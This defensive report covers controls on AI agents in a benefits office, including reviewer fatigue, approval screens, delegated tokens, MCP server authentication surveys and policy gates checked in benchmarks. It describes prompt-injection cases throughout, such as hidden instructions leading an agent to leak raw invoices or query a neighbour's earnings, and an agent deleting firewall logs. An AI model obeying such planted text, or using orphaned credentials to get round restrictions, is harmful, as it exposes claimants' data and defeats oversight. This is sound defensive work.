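Too many approval requests can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to the reviewer with one that refers 500. The outcome is worse with 500, despite the additional oversight. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that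 tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Staff may also resent having to review an agent's steps. The German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said that employees with heavy workloads saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as an added burden. An office that adds 20 hours of approvals without reducing other duties should expect staff to approve steps quickly without checking them carefully.

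### Better ways to use the reviewers' time

One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals, each covering more. The benefits agent's proposed status and its letter depend on the same calculation, so a caseworker could approve them together. The office would then need 400 approvals a day and could spend three minutes on each in the same 20 hours.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention, though. In one of Yan's groups, an automated check handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in that group blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than those who saw all 18 actions. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day.

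The information shown to the reviewer seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, and the file's name doesn't show that it contains raw invoices.

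In one study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of approval screen. People who saw a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and to 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth screen had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps into one statement of what would happen, and people using it approved 24%. With only 20 people in each group, the last improvement could be due to chance, though the overall decline is less likely to be.

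The better screens took longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the linked statement against 16 seconds for the short description. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% against 92%. In a benefits office, refusing more correct letters would delay claimants, so the office should track wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. The linked statement did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the statement.

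For the claimant with the five-week payslip, a useful screen would show the exact letter and address, the old and new amounts of support, and the source of each figure. It would put the number of weeks the payslip covers next to the weekly earnings, so the caseworker could spot a mismatch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agent permissions, recommends that such tools also show whether an action is reversible and let users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. A caseworker who can reject only the letter may soon receive another with the same wrong sum.

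Another remedy is to have a person approve the agent's plan before it begins. NIST's specialists mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but they may reject many plans because they prefer another method, not because they see a danger.

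In benefits work, the agent writes its plan before reading the payslip, so the plan cannot show that the payslip covers five weeks. A caseworker would still need to check the result. A check partway through could save some effort, because an error in weekly earnings is easier to fix before the agent has written the letter. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results do not show that people caught more dangerous actions.

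Standing rules, which settle routine questions in advance, worked poorly in Yan's study. Participants in one group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. The group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions. Managers in a government office should set firm rules for the whole service instead of leaving each caseworker to set their own.

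Checking a random sample of cases takes less staff time than approving each one in advance, but it cannot protect most of the claimants affected by errors. A 5% sample of the benefits office's cases would be 20 a day. At the invented rate of four errors a day used earlier, the sample would include one error about every five days. Sampling can still show whether the agent is getting worse, and it suits the tax queries better than letters that reduce someone's support. The Canadian guide recommends spot checks. It also recommends having experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand for comparison, which helps staff keep the skills they need to judge its work.

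The office could also test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested its paid participants. It might occasionally insert a proposal with a known mistake and make sure nothing goes out if a caseworker approves it. The share of these mistakes that caseworkers catch would be a better measure of their reviewing than the number of approvals they complete.

Finally, software can do some of the checking. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers faced, far more than the testers stopped themselves. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and software may recognise a plainly destructive command more easily than a wrong benefits decision. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions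 and that a person must also approve high-stakes ones. As with the sepsis teams, one of the checking agents should be responsible for the outcome. Where the law requires a human to make the final decision, an automated check can only assist that person.

### How far to go beyond low-risk work

The security agencies would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the work a benefits office might want them to do. The agencies are cautious because, they say, security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

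Government Transformation Magazine's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government* quotes James Lowe, a former civil servant on Anthropic's Applied AI team, telling a workshop of senior civil servants that "the technology isn't the blocker. The permission is". He said finance and pharmaceuticals use agents far more than government does, although government's data rules are not much stricter. In his view, departments fall behind because their approval structures are so fragmented that nobody knows who may authorise a project or who has to carry it out. He predicted that departments that have worked out who can approve a project will move fastest.

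Lowe's employer sells agents, and he presented two of its products in the same talk. The magazine ran the workshop with a supplier, Cloudscaler, and Amazon Web Services also gave a presentation. But the German officials' accounts of separate review units with vetoes support his diagnosis. A government can answer his question in writing, as Canada did in its directive. The 2023 text requires the department's deputy head to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board to approve a Level IV system.

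A person's authority to approve an action does not mean they should approve it. The Canadian and Australian guidance allows agents to do more sensitive work largely because a person approves the consequential steps, but the experiments suggest that such approvals often fail when they are frequent and poorly presented. The comparison with private firms is also weaker than it looks, because a benefits claimant, unlike most bank customers, cannot switch to another provider.

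The stronger case for wider use is that caseworkers make mistakes too, and that delays harm claimants. An agent that reads payslips more accurately than a hurried caseworker could leave people better off even if reviewers miss some of its errors. An office should test that claim by comparing the agent with caseworkers on the same closed cases before relying on the agent for live decisions.

In the meantime, the benefits office could start with work that would satisfy the security agencies, such as helping caseworkers search the policy manual without any claimant data, and widen the agent's role in stages. If the agent later works on live claims, the office should budget for review from the start, as the Canadian guide recommends. If it can pay for only ten hours of review a day, it should give the agent 200 cases instead of 400, so that reviewers still have the same time for each approval.

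## Giving each agent an identity and recording on whose behalf it acts

An agent uses an account each time it calls a tool in another system. That account determines what the agent can open, and its name usually appears in the other system's log. If the name is wrong or too general, an investigator cannot tell whether a caseworker or the agent looked up the earnings figures used in a letter.

### Three ways to give an agent access

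The quickest way to give an agent access is for a caseworker to share her own login with it, or to run it on her computer under her account. The tax system then logs every query under her name, whether she or the agent made it. If the agent reads a neighbour's record, she cannot prove that she didn't read it herself. The system lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which is reliable proof of who carried out an action. Anyone who steals the login can also open everything she can, including her mailbox and every claim she may read. In its August post on agent identity, NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, but says that giving agents personal logins has quickly become common. Sharing can even begin halfway through a task, because an agent that can ask its user for more information can ask for a password.

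With a shared service account, the agent does not need the caseworker's login, but the log records all 6,000 daily calls under a program's name without naming a person. If the office's printing software uses the same account, the log does not show which program made a call. The credential is often an API key, a fixed string of characters that one program presents to another. NIST points out that such a key does not prove who is using it and tends to give broad access. Someone who stole the key could read the records of every claimant the account covers until the office changed it. The office has a reason to delay, because changing the key interrupts every program that uses it.

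In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and uses authority that a named person, such as a caseworker, delegates to it for a task. The log records both names. A stolen token gives access only to what the caseworker delegated, and the agent's own credential gives no access to claim files without a delegation. However, this arrangement takes more work to set up, and the server that issues the tokens becomes a new target for attackers.

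NIST favours this approach and wants each agent's credentials bound to the user or system that operates it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, that an agent should function only when a user has delegated authority to it. Under this rule, the benefits agent could not start on the overnight post by itself. A duty manager would first have to delegate those cases, and her name would appear in the log.

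### One tax query, step by step

Suppose a caseworker assigns the part-time worker's case to the agent, and the agent is about to request three months of earnings. The details below are invented.

**Registration.** Before the agent handles any case, the office enters it in a registry of all its agents. The entry gives the agent's unique identifier, accountable manager, purpose, and software and model version, and lists the systems it may contact. The tax department must also agree to recognise the office's agents, and there may be no common scheme for doing so. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

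**Proof of identity.** When the agent starts, a service in the office's data centre checks which program is running and on which machine. If both match the registration, the service issues a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour and a private key, which is a secret number the agent uses to sign messages. The agent therefore needs no stored password. The certificate proves which program is running, but not whether a hidden instruction has misled the model.

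**Exchange.** The caseworker logged in that morning and holds a token that covers all her work. The case system sends this token to the office's authorisation server, and the agent presents its certificate. The server checks both and issues a new token that contains:

- the caseworker's name, as the person whose authority the agent is using
- the agent's identifier, as the party making the request
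- the tax system's name, so that any other system should refuse the token
- permission to read this claimant's earnings for three months
- an expiry time five minutes away.

The program that runs the model keeps the token and attaches it to the query. The model never receives the token, so a hidden instruction cannot lead the model to copy it into a letter.

The tax system checks that the token has a valid signature from the server, has not expired and names the tax system as its destination. It then checks that the caseworker and the agent are both allowed to read these earnings. Ibrahim and Li require this double test for every action, with the system validating both the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment. If either test fails, the tax system refuses the request. Otherwise it returns the earnings and records the names of the caseworker and the agent with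 the case number. A tax system too old to accept tokens would need other software in front of it to do this.

The token expires after five minutes. Even if the agent requested a new token for each of its three queries per case, the server would need to issue only 1,200 a day for these queries.

### What each standard adds

The office can use existing standards for this exchange, most of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

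| Standard | What it adds to the tax query | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A limited token in place of a shared password; an extension, token exchange, produces the token with both names | IETF standard since 2012; token exchange since 2020 |
| SPIFFE | The certificate that identifies the running agent | Open specification, already in use |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | A link between the token and a key that only the agent holds | IETF standard since 2023 |
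| Rich Authorization Requests | A detailed permission, down to the claimant and the months | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Transaction tokens | The names and purpose behind a request, passed on to later systems | In development |

Ordinary tokens work for anyone who presents them. DPoP addresses this by including a fingerprint of the agent's key in the token. For each query, the agent uses that key to sign a short statement of where the request is going and when. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature, but one who controls the agent's machine may still be able to.

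A traditional OAuth permission is a short label such as "read tax records", which could cover the whole population. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer standard, lets the office's server specify the action and the record in a structured form that the tax system can check.

Transaction tokens would help once the query is inside the tax department. The receiving system may pass it to a separate earnings database, which might otherwise be able to identify only the trusted system that sent the request. A transaction token would identify the caseworker and the agent to the database, and help ensure that authority narrows at each step. In August, NIST said this was still being explored in the specification. It also listed two emerging standards that build on OAuth and SPIFFE, one for identifying programs that work across several systems.

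OAuth 2.1, which tidies up the older standard, was also a draft when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) listed the standards NIST was considering. An office that buys a product built on a draft standard should ask which version it uses and who will pay to update it.

OAuth suits the single benefits agent better than a team of agents. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. If the benefits agent handed its calculation to a second agent, the office would have to issue another token for that step and make sure it allowed less than the first.

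### What a stolen token opens

Suppose a token gives access to every claimant's tax records, and a thief who copies it can read one record a second (an invented rate). If the thief copies the token as soon as the server issues it, they can read 28,800 records before an eight-hour token expires, but only 300 before a five-minute token does. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life, the thief has on average four hours left with the eight-hour token and two and a half minutes with the five-minute one.

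But exposing 300 people's earnings would still be a serious breach. The token in the tax query gives access to only one claimant's earnings, however fast a thief works, so narrowing what a token can access protects more people than shortening its life. A short life limits how long anyone can misuse the access the token does allow, and it also matters when the office suspends the agent. Many systems accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuing server that it is still valid, so a suspended agent with an eight-hour token might keep working all day.

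Short-lived tokens protect less against a thief who has continuing access to the system. Someone who can read the agent's log in real time could copy each new token and use it at once, collecting 400 claimants' earnings in a day. DPoP would block this unless the log also contained the key. NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in logs and settings files, which is also where Claude found the property map's tokens. Short-lived tokens also make the office more dependent on its authorisation server, because the agent would lose access to tax records within five minutes if the server failed.

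On 15 September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

### Why the requester's authority must travel with the request

In the six security agencies' patching example, an employee with no right to delete firewall logs gets the agent to delete them while applying a patch. The deletion succeeds because the firewall checks only the agent's account, and the logs may have been the only evidence of what the employee had done. Giving the agent its own identity would not have helped, because the firewall could already identify the agent.

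Now suppose the agent has to exchange the employee's token for a new one before it acts. The authorisation server grants only actions that both the employee and the agent may perform. If the employee may request patches, the agent installs the patch. The server refuses it a token for deleting the firewall logs and records the employee's name beside the refused request. This protects the logs even if the agent misunderstood what the employee asked for.

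If an administrator with the right to delete logs made the same request, only a limit on the agent itself would stop the deletion. The benefits office has the same problem, because its caseworkers are allowed to open many claims. If the agent's token copied all of a caseworker's rights, the letter in white type could still lead the agent to look up a neighbour's earnings. The exchange in the tax query therefore narrows the token to the open case.

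Restrictions can also be lost between systems. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The credential only authorises the agent to send mail, and the mail system only checks that the credential is valid. Each check succeeds, but nothing limits the agent to that summary or to Alice. In the patching example, permission to install a patch similarly became permission to change files.

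Even a well-designed token cannot prevent every misuse of the authority it grants. If a claimant's letter contains a hidden instruction to propose approval of her claim, the agent can obey without exceeding anyone's authority. To catch this, the office needs rules for each action and a caseworker who checks the result.

### When the agent's owner leaves

The benefits agent's identity involves both the manager accountable for it and the caseworker who delegates a particular case. If the caseworker resigns, the office closes her account and the server stops exchanging her tokens, so the agent can no longer act for her. Her open cases wait until a colleague takes them over, but the agent continues to work for other caseworkers as before.

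The manager's departure is harder to handle because no tax query depends on her being there, so the agent could keep working for months with nobody reviewing its access. The personnel system should therefore notify the registry that she is leaving, so that the office can pause the agent if nobody has taken it over by her last day. Her successor should review the agent's permissions before accepting it, because she may have been the only person who knew the reasons for some of them.

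The other two arrangements work less well when a manager leaves. An agent that uses the manager's own login stops when the office closes the account, perhaps halfway through a case. IT staff may be tempted to keep the account open, but the log would then show a former employee reading tax records. A service account stays active. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, ones that no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access. For example, an agent could use a forgotten agent's key to get around a restriction.

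There is little official advice on this. Booth and colleagues ask the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They suggest that the System for Cross-domain Identity Management standard could create, update and revoke agent identities across several systems. This would help the office remove a retired agent everywhere at once, but somebody still has to decide to retire it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a consultancy's guide, proposes a named owner for every decision from registration to retirement. It warns that staff responding to an incident cannot revoke an agent's authority unless they can locate that authority.

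### What a survey of tool servers found

Many organisations connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers a set of tools, such as a search of the policy manual, in a form that any compatible agent can use. If the server does not check who is making each request, the office's exchange of tokens does not protect anything behind that server.

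In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often servers on the internet make that check. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

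The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers. Most appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a real customer database that its operator had meant to be an internal service. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

The researchers then examined the servers that used OAuth. All 119 that they could fully test had at least one flaw, and they found 325 flaws in total. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the tested servers, involved letting unknown programs register themselves. On a server with this flaw, an attacker might register a program with a return address they control, then send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approves the request, the server sends the attacker a code that can unlock the victim's account. The team did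 not carry any attack through to real users' data, so the study does not show that any data was stolen.

Those 119 servers are also an unusual group. All of them allowed programs to register themselves, and Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 316 others, which may include the better-protected servers, because strict enterprise access controls blocked the tests.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a later audit, reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers with fixed tokens, so it is comparable with about 70% in the earlier study, not with the 40.55%. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the audit found 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without any credential.

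Neither study sampled servers inside private networks, and Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not reach them. A benefits office therefore cannot use either study's percentages to estimate how many of its own servers are open. An internal server could be safer, because the office knows which agents should connect and can register each one by hand instead of letting agents register themselves. It could also be less safe, if its developers left out authentication because they expected the network to block outsiders. The exposed customer database shows how badly that assumption can fail. Even if the network is properly closed, an open server would accept requests from any compromised laptop or misdirected agent on the network.

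Older MCP servers may also lack authentication, because the first version of the protocol did not require it. Rules for OAuth were added in March 2025, and a revision that June required servers to check that a token was meant for them. An office should find out which version each internal server follows, require authentication on all of them, and test them for the same flaws.

### NIST's identity project and the disputes over it

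The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry, is developing guidance on agent identity. It released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August post that drew on those comments, reports more than 600 formal responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

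The project is still at the comment stage. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has released a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously, without a deadline. It eventually plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratories. The first phase covers agents that an organisation runs itself, which would include the benefits agent. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the office deal with a claimant whose own AI agent fills in forms and sends letters in her name.

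The respondents disagree about how far to rely on existing standards. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, strongly support applying established standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. SpruceID, a digital identity company, wants NIST to compare OAuth delegation with a model in which the agent carries verifiable credentials listing what it may do. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID acknowledges that it makes software for such credentials, so it would benefit if NIST preferred them. Its proposal to compare the security, scalability and running costs of the two models is still fair.

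*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) covers responses to a separate NIST request for views on agent security. It finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) likewise distinguishes the need for clearer practice with today's protocols from harder long-term questions about highly autonomous agents and delegated authority.

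Another dispute is about how much an agent's identity can prove. Several readers who commented on NIST's August post argued that a system can identify every agent and approve every request, yet fail to track whether the work still matches what the person originally authorised. One thought that identity management could not simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions raised a related point in their formal comments, asking for logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

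The token in the tax query only partly meets that requirement. It records that a caseworker let the agent read three months of earnings, but not that she was asking about part-time work. The office could store her original request under the same case number so that an investigator can compare it with the agent's calls.

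## Setting and enforcing permissions for each action

The token in the tax query lets the agent read limited data from one system for five minutes. But some limits the office wants, such as one letter per case, apply across several calls and systems. The office needs to set rules for every action and use software to apply them to each call.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

A permission is a rule that software other than the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. The easiest way to set a rule is to write it in the agent's instructions, such as "Query only the tax record of the claimant whose case is open," and the model will probably follow it most of the time. But the tax system never receives that instruction, so it cannot use it to block a query. The model also reads the instruction in the same input as the claimant's letter, and may query the wrong record if it misreads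 the instruction or follows a hidden one in the letter.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent that handled simulated customer service for an airline, with the airline's written policy in its prompt. Of its calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke a rule the researchers had encoded from that policy. In many of these cases, the agent made several changes after the customer had said yes only once. The rate falls to 36.8% if one yes can cover a batch. The researchers then placed a program between the agent and its tools to check each call against rules drawn from the policy. On the stricter count (one yes per change), the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a simulated shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

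In these tests, the agent completed more of the airline tasks with the gate, and its shop results did not change significantly. The gate also helped when the tests used a second, larger model, which broke the airline's rules in 86.9% of such calls without the gate and 7.1% with it. The first model was a fairly small one that anyone can download, and a stronger model might follow its prompt better. The violation rates leave out any part of the policy that the researchers did not encode, so the true rates could be higher.

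Ibrahim and Li likewise argue that guardrails in the prompt cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They want least privilege built into the system so that it does not depend on how the model behaves.

### One tool call, from request to ruling

The policy decision point allows or denies each tool call, and an enforcement point between the agent and its tools carries out the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for every request.

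Suppose the benefits agent is working on the part-time worker's claim, which the office has numbered case 2217. The model outputs a call to query a tax record, naming a person and three months. The enforcement point holds the call and sends its details to the decision point, which checks:

- the tool: whether "query a tax record" is on the agent's allow list, the list of tools it may use
- the arguments: whether the call requests only earnings, and for no more than three months
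- the requester: whether the caseworker who delegated the case may see these earnings herself
- the case: whether case 2217 is still open and the person named in the call is its claimant
- the remaining limits: whether the agent has any tax queries left for this case.

If every check succeeds, the decision point allows the call and the enforcement point passes it to the tax system. If any check fails, the decision point refuses the call and the agent receives an error with the reason, so it can try something else or stop. For actions that need a caseworker's approval, the decision point holds the call until the caseworker decides.

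*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system for agents that applies rules forbidding a tool call before rules allowing it. If no rule matches, the system blocks the call, so an office that forgets to write a rule gets a blocked task instead of an unauthorised action.

The gate built by Yu and colleagues takes its facts only from tool results and from what the user writes. If the model generates text saying that a caseworker has approved a letter, that text has no effect. Each approval covers one attempt, so the agent needs a new one to try again. In the benefits office, the claimant's identity should come from a field in the case system, because anyone can write a name in a letter.

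These checks do not need a language model. Yu and colleagues' gate took about three microseconds per decision, while a comparable check by a second language model made the airline simulations take 74% longer. However, simple rules can only test what someone has written as a rule, such as whether an address matches the one on file. They cannot judge whether a letter explains backdating correctly.

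### The benefits agent's permission table

The office can turn its earlier grades into rules that software can enforce. The limits below are invented and leave some room above what the part-time worker's case needed. The decision point refuses any call the table does not cover.

| Tool | Arguments the rule accepts | Limit per case | Ruling if the checks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file | The open case | 10 reads | Allow |
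| Search the policy manual | The current approved manual | 10 searches | Allow |
| Query a tax record | The claimant on the open case; earnings only; the last three months | 4 queries | Allow, and add to the pool for later review |
| Draft a letter | The open case; an office template | 5 drafts | Allow |
| Propose a case status | The open case; a status from the office's list | 2 proposals | Hold for a caseworker |
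| Send the letter | The exact draft the caseworker approved; the address on file | 1 letter | Hold for a caseworker |

In case 2217, the agent requests the claimant's earnings for the last three months. The decision point allows the call because the case is open, the request is about its claimant, and the agent has not yet made any of its four permitted tax queries. It then reduces the number of remaining queries to three.

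If the claimant's letter contains the white-type instruction to include a neighbour's earnings, and the model follows it by querying the neighbour's record, the decision point refuses the query and the earnings never reach the model. The tool is on the list, and the caseworker might be entitled to see that record in another case, but the neighbour is not the claimant in case 2217.

A call can also break a limit without any attack. The caseworker approves the letter and the agent sends it, but the mail system does not reply, so the agent tries again. The decision point refuses the second call because the agent has already used its limit of one letter. A member of staff can then check in the mail system whether the first copy went out.

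### Roles, attributes and task-scoped grants

Role-based rules are one of several ways to set permissions. They attach permissions to a job, for example "benefits agents may query tax records". They are easy to manage because an office can give every benefits agent the same role, but this example rule would also let an agent handling one person's claim query the tax record of that person's neighbour.

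Attribute-based rules check facts about the request. For example, a rule might allow a query only when the case is open and the person named is its claimant. This blocks a query about a neighbour, but a rule applied to each request separately does not limit how many letters the agent sends.

A task-scoped grant gives the agent permissions for one piece of work. For case 2217, it could cover three months of the claimant's earnings, two status proposals and one letter, and expire when the case closes. This gives the agent the least access of the three, but the office would have to issue 400 grants a day. Staff could not write that many by hand, so software would have to fill in a template from each case file, and an error in the template would affect every case.

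The office can combine all three. The agent's role can determine its list of tools, attributes can match a query to a case, and the grant can record how much the agent may still do. Ibrahim and Li use a related method that bases access on relationships, such as a caseworker's link to a case and the case's link to a claimant. It adds the agent's limits on top of an organisation's existing access rules, so the office would not have to rewrite its rules for caseworkers.

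### Stating authority as effects

Even a narrow list of tools can permit more than the office intended. The credential meant for sending one summary to Alice, for example, allowed the agent to send any mail. Wei and Xiong therefore argue that authority should be defined by effects, meaning the results of a call. An effect includes an action and the resource it applies to, with recipients and an amount where relevant. For example, an agent would be permitted to "disclose the letter in case 2217 to its claimant" rather than to "use the mail tool", which specifies only an interface.

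The difference matters most when an agent can do a job in more than one way. The benefits agent might read the payslip with the office's own software, or upload it to an outside company's document reader. Even if the office granted only the permissions the second plan needs, the agent could still disclose the payslip unnecessarily. Wei and Xiong conclude that least privilege should guide the choice of plan first, and then the choice of permissions.

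The decision point needs information on what each call can do so that it can check effects before they happen. Wei and Xiong propose an effect contract, a signed list of every effect a call might have, including effects in other systems. If it is unclear whether a call has some effect, the contract should list it anyway.

Their permit condition uses a few symbols. G is the grant, C(G) is the set of effects it allows, and K(c) is the effect contract for a call c. S is the current state, which records what the agent has already used. A ⊆ B means that everything in set A is also in set B. Permit(plan, G, S) is true exactly when the following conditions hold. The delegation row applies only if a sub-agent is involved.

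| Part | Condition | In case 2217 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone issued G before the work began, and the office has met its obligations | A caseworker has approved the letter |
| Plan | K(c₁) ∪ K(c₂) ∪ … ∪ K(cₙ) ⊆ C(G) | The planned calls together have no effect outside the grant |
| Call | K(c) ⊆ C(G) for every call c | Each call still fits the grant when the agent makes it |
| Delegation | For a sub-agent's grant H, C(H) ⊆ C(G), and H keeps all of G's obligations and limits | A letter-writing sub-agent cannot gain access to tax records that the main agent lacks |
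| Flow | The labels on the data allow it to go to this recipient | The claimant's earnings may go only to her |
| State | S has room under every limit, and the system reserves that room at once | The agent has not used its one letter |

In the original formula, delegation has no separate term because the sub-agent's own grant replaces G. The plan and call conditions apply the same limit at different times, since a set of calls stays within the grant if each call does. The system checks the plan when it issues the grant and whenever the agent changes its plan. It checks each call as the agent makes it, using the contract for the tool's current version. If a tool began sending copies to another department after an update, a call to it would therefore fail the call check.

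Wei and Xiong prove five results from this model, each of which depends on certain hypotheses:

| Result | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Delegation never adds authority | Grants and credentials carry valid signatures, and every enforcement point applies the permit condition |
| Text the agent reads cannot widen its authority | Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel separate from that text, and every effect passes a check |
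| Every effect falls within the grant | Genuine contracts list every effect of every call, and every effect passes a check |
| Shared limits hold when several agents act at once | A single ledger checks and reserves in one step, counts a retry only once, and refuses calls when it is unavailable |
| Restrictions survive as a call moves between systems | Each system keeps the data's labels and the full meaning of the restrictions |

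The proofs are short, and the third result follows almost directly from its hypotheses. If the contracts list every effect and the system refuses any call with an effect outside the grant, no such effect can occur. The results are most useful as a list of what an office would have to verify. The contracts are likely to be the hardest to verify. The benefits office can ask the tax department what a query triggers, but an outside supplier may not know or may not tell the office everything.

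The second result also doesn't cover choices that the grant leaves open, which a hidden instruction can still influence. For example, if the grant allowed letters to either the claimant or her representative, a sentence hidden in a document could lead the agent to choose the representative.

Wei and Xiong specify the model but have not measured it in operation. They compared it with 55 recent systems and found none that covered all five parts: grant, plan, delegation, flow and state. They also note that MCP has no built-in field for the labels their model needs. An office can already use the idea of effects in its permission table, but it cannot yet buy a proven product that enforces the whole condition.

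### Limits that sub-agents share

Suppose the office splits case 2217 between two sub-agents, one for the change in earnings and one for backdating, and permits each to send one letter. Each obeys its limit, but the claimant receives two letters, possibly stating different amounts of support. In Wei and Xiong's version of this example, two agents that are each permitted one purchase will make two in total.

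A shared counter is not enough by itself. If both sub-agents look at it in the same instant, both see that nobody has sent a letter, and both go ahead. The system therefore has to check the limit and reserve the letter in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. At every moment, the number of reserved letters plus the number sent must be no more than the limit:

reserved + sent ≤ 1

When the earnings agent reserves the letter, the total becomes 1, so the system refuses the backdating agent's request. After the letter goes out, the ledger counts it as sent instead of reserved, and the total stays at 1. If the mail system doesn't confirm that it sent the letter, the ledger keeps counting it as sent until someone finds out whether it did. Each letter carries a reference number that stays the same if the agent retries, so the mail system can recognise a duplicate.

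As with the sepsis teams, one sub-agent should be responsible for the whole reply, so that the single letter covers both earnings and backdating.

Limits per case have a similar gap. An attacker who could open 1,000 false cases would have 1,000 grants, each allowing one letter and four tax queries. Wei and Xiong propose a further limit that covers all of one party's tasks over a period. The benefits office, which handles 400 cases a day, might stop the agent at 450 letters and investigate. Every case would then depend on the shared ledger, and if it failed, all sending would have to stop.

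### What tests of enforcement systems found

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. Attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads, and the researchers count how often the attackers achieve their goal. The researchers also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a system could stop every attack by blocking every call, but the agent could then do no useful work.

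Progent is one of the main systems against which researchers compare newer ones. A language model reads the user's request and writes permission rules for that task, then may propose changes as the agent learns more. Separate software checks whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of the changes needed approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every request for wider permissions approved. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

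Tests from 2026 are less favourable. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller model, alongside their own gate. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses the full set of tasks to compare Progent with a new system, also called SecureClaw, and with CaMeL, which tracks where the agent's data came from.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, all task types | 1.0% | 76.3% |
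| Progent | *SecureClaw*, all task types | 3.8% | 60.8% |
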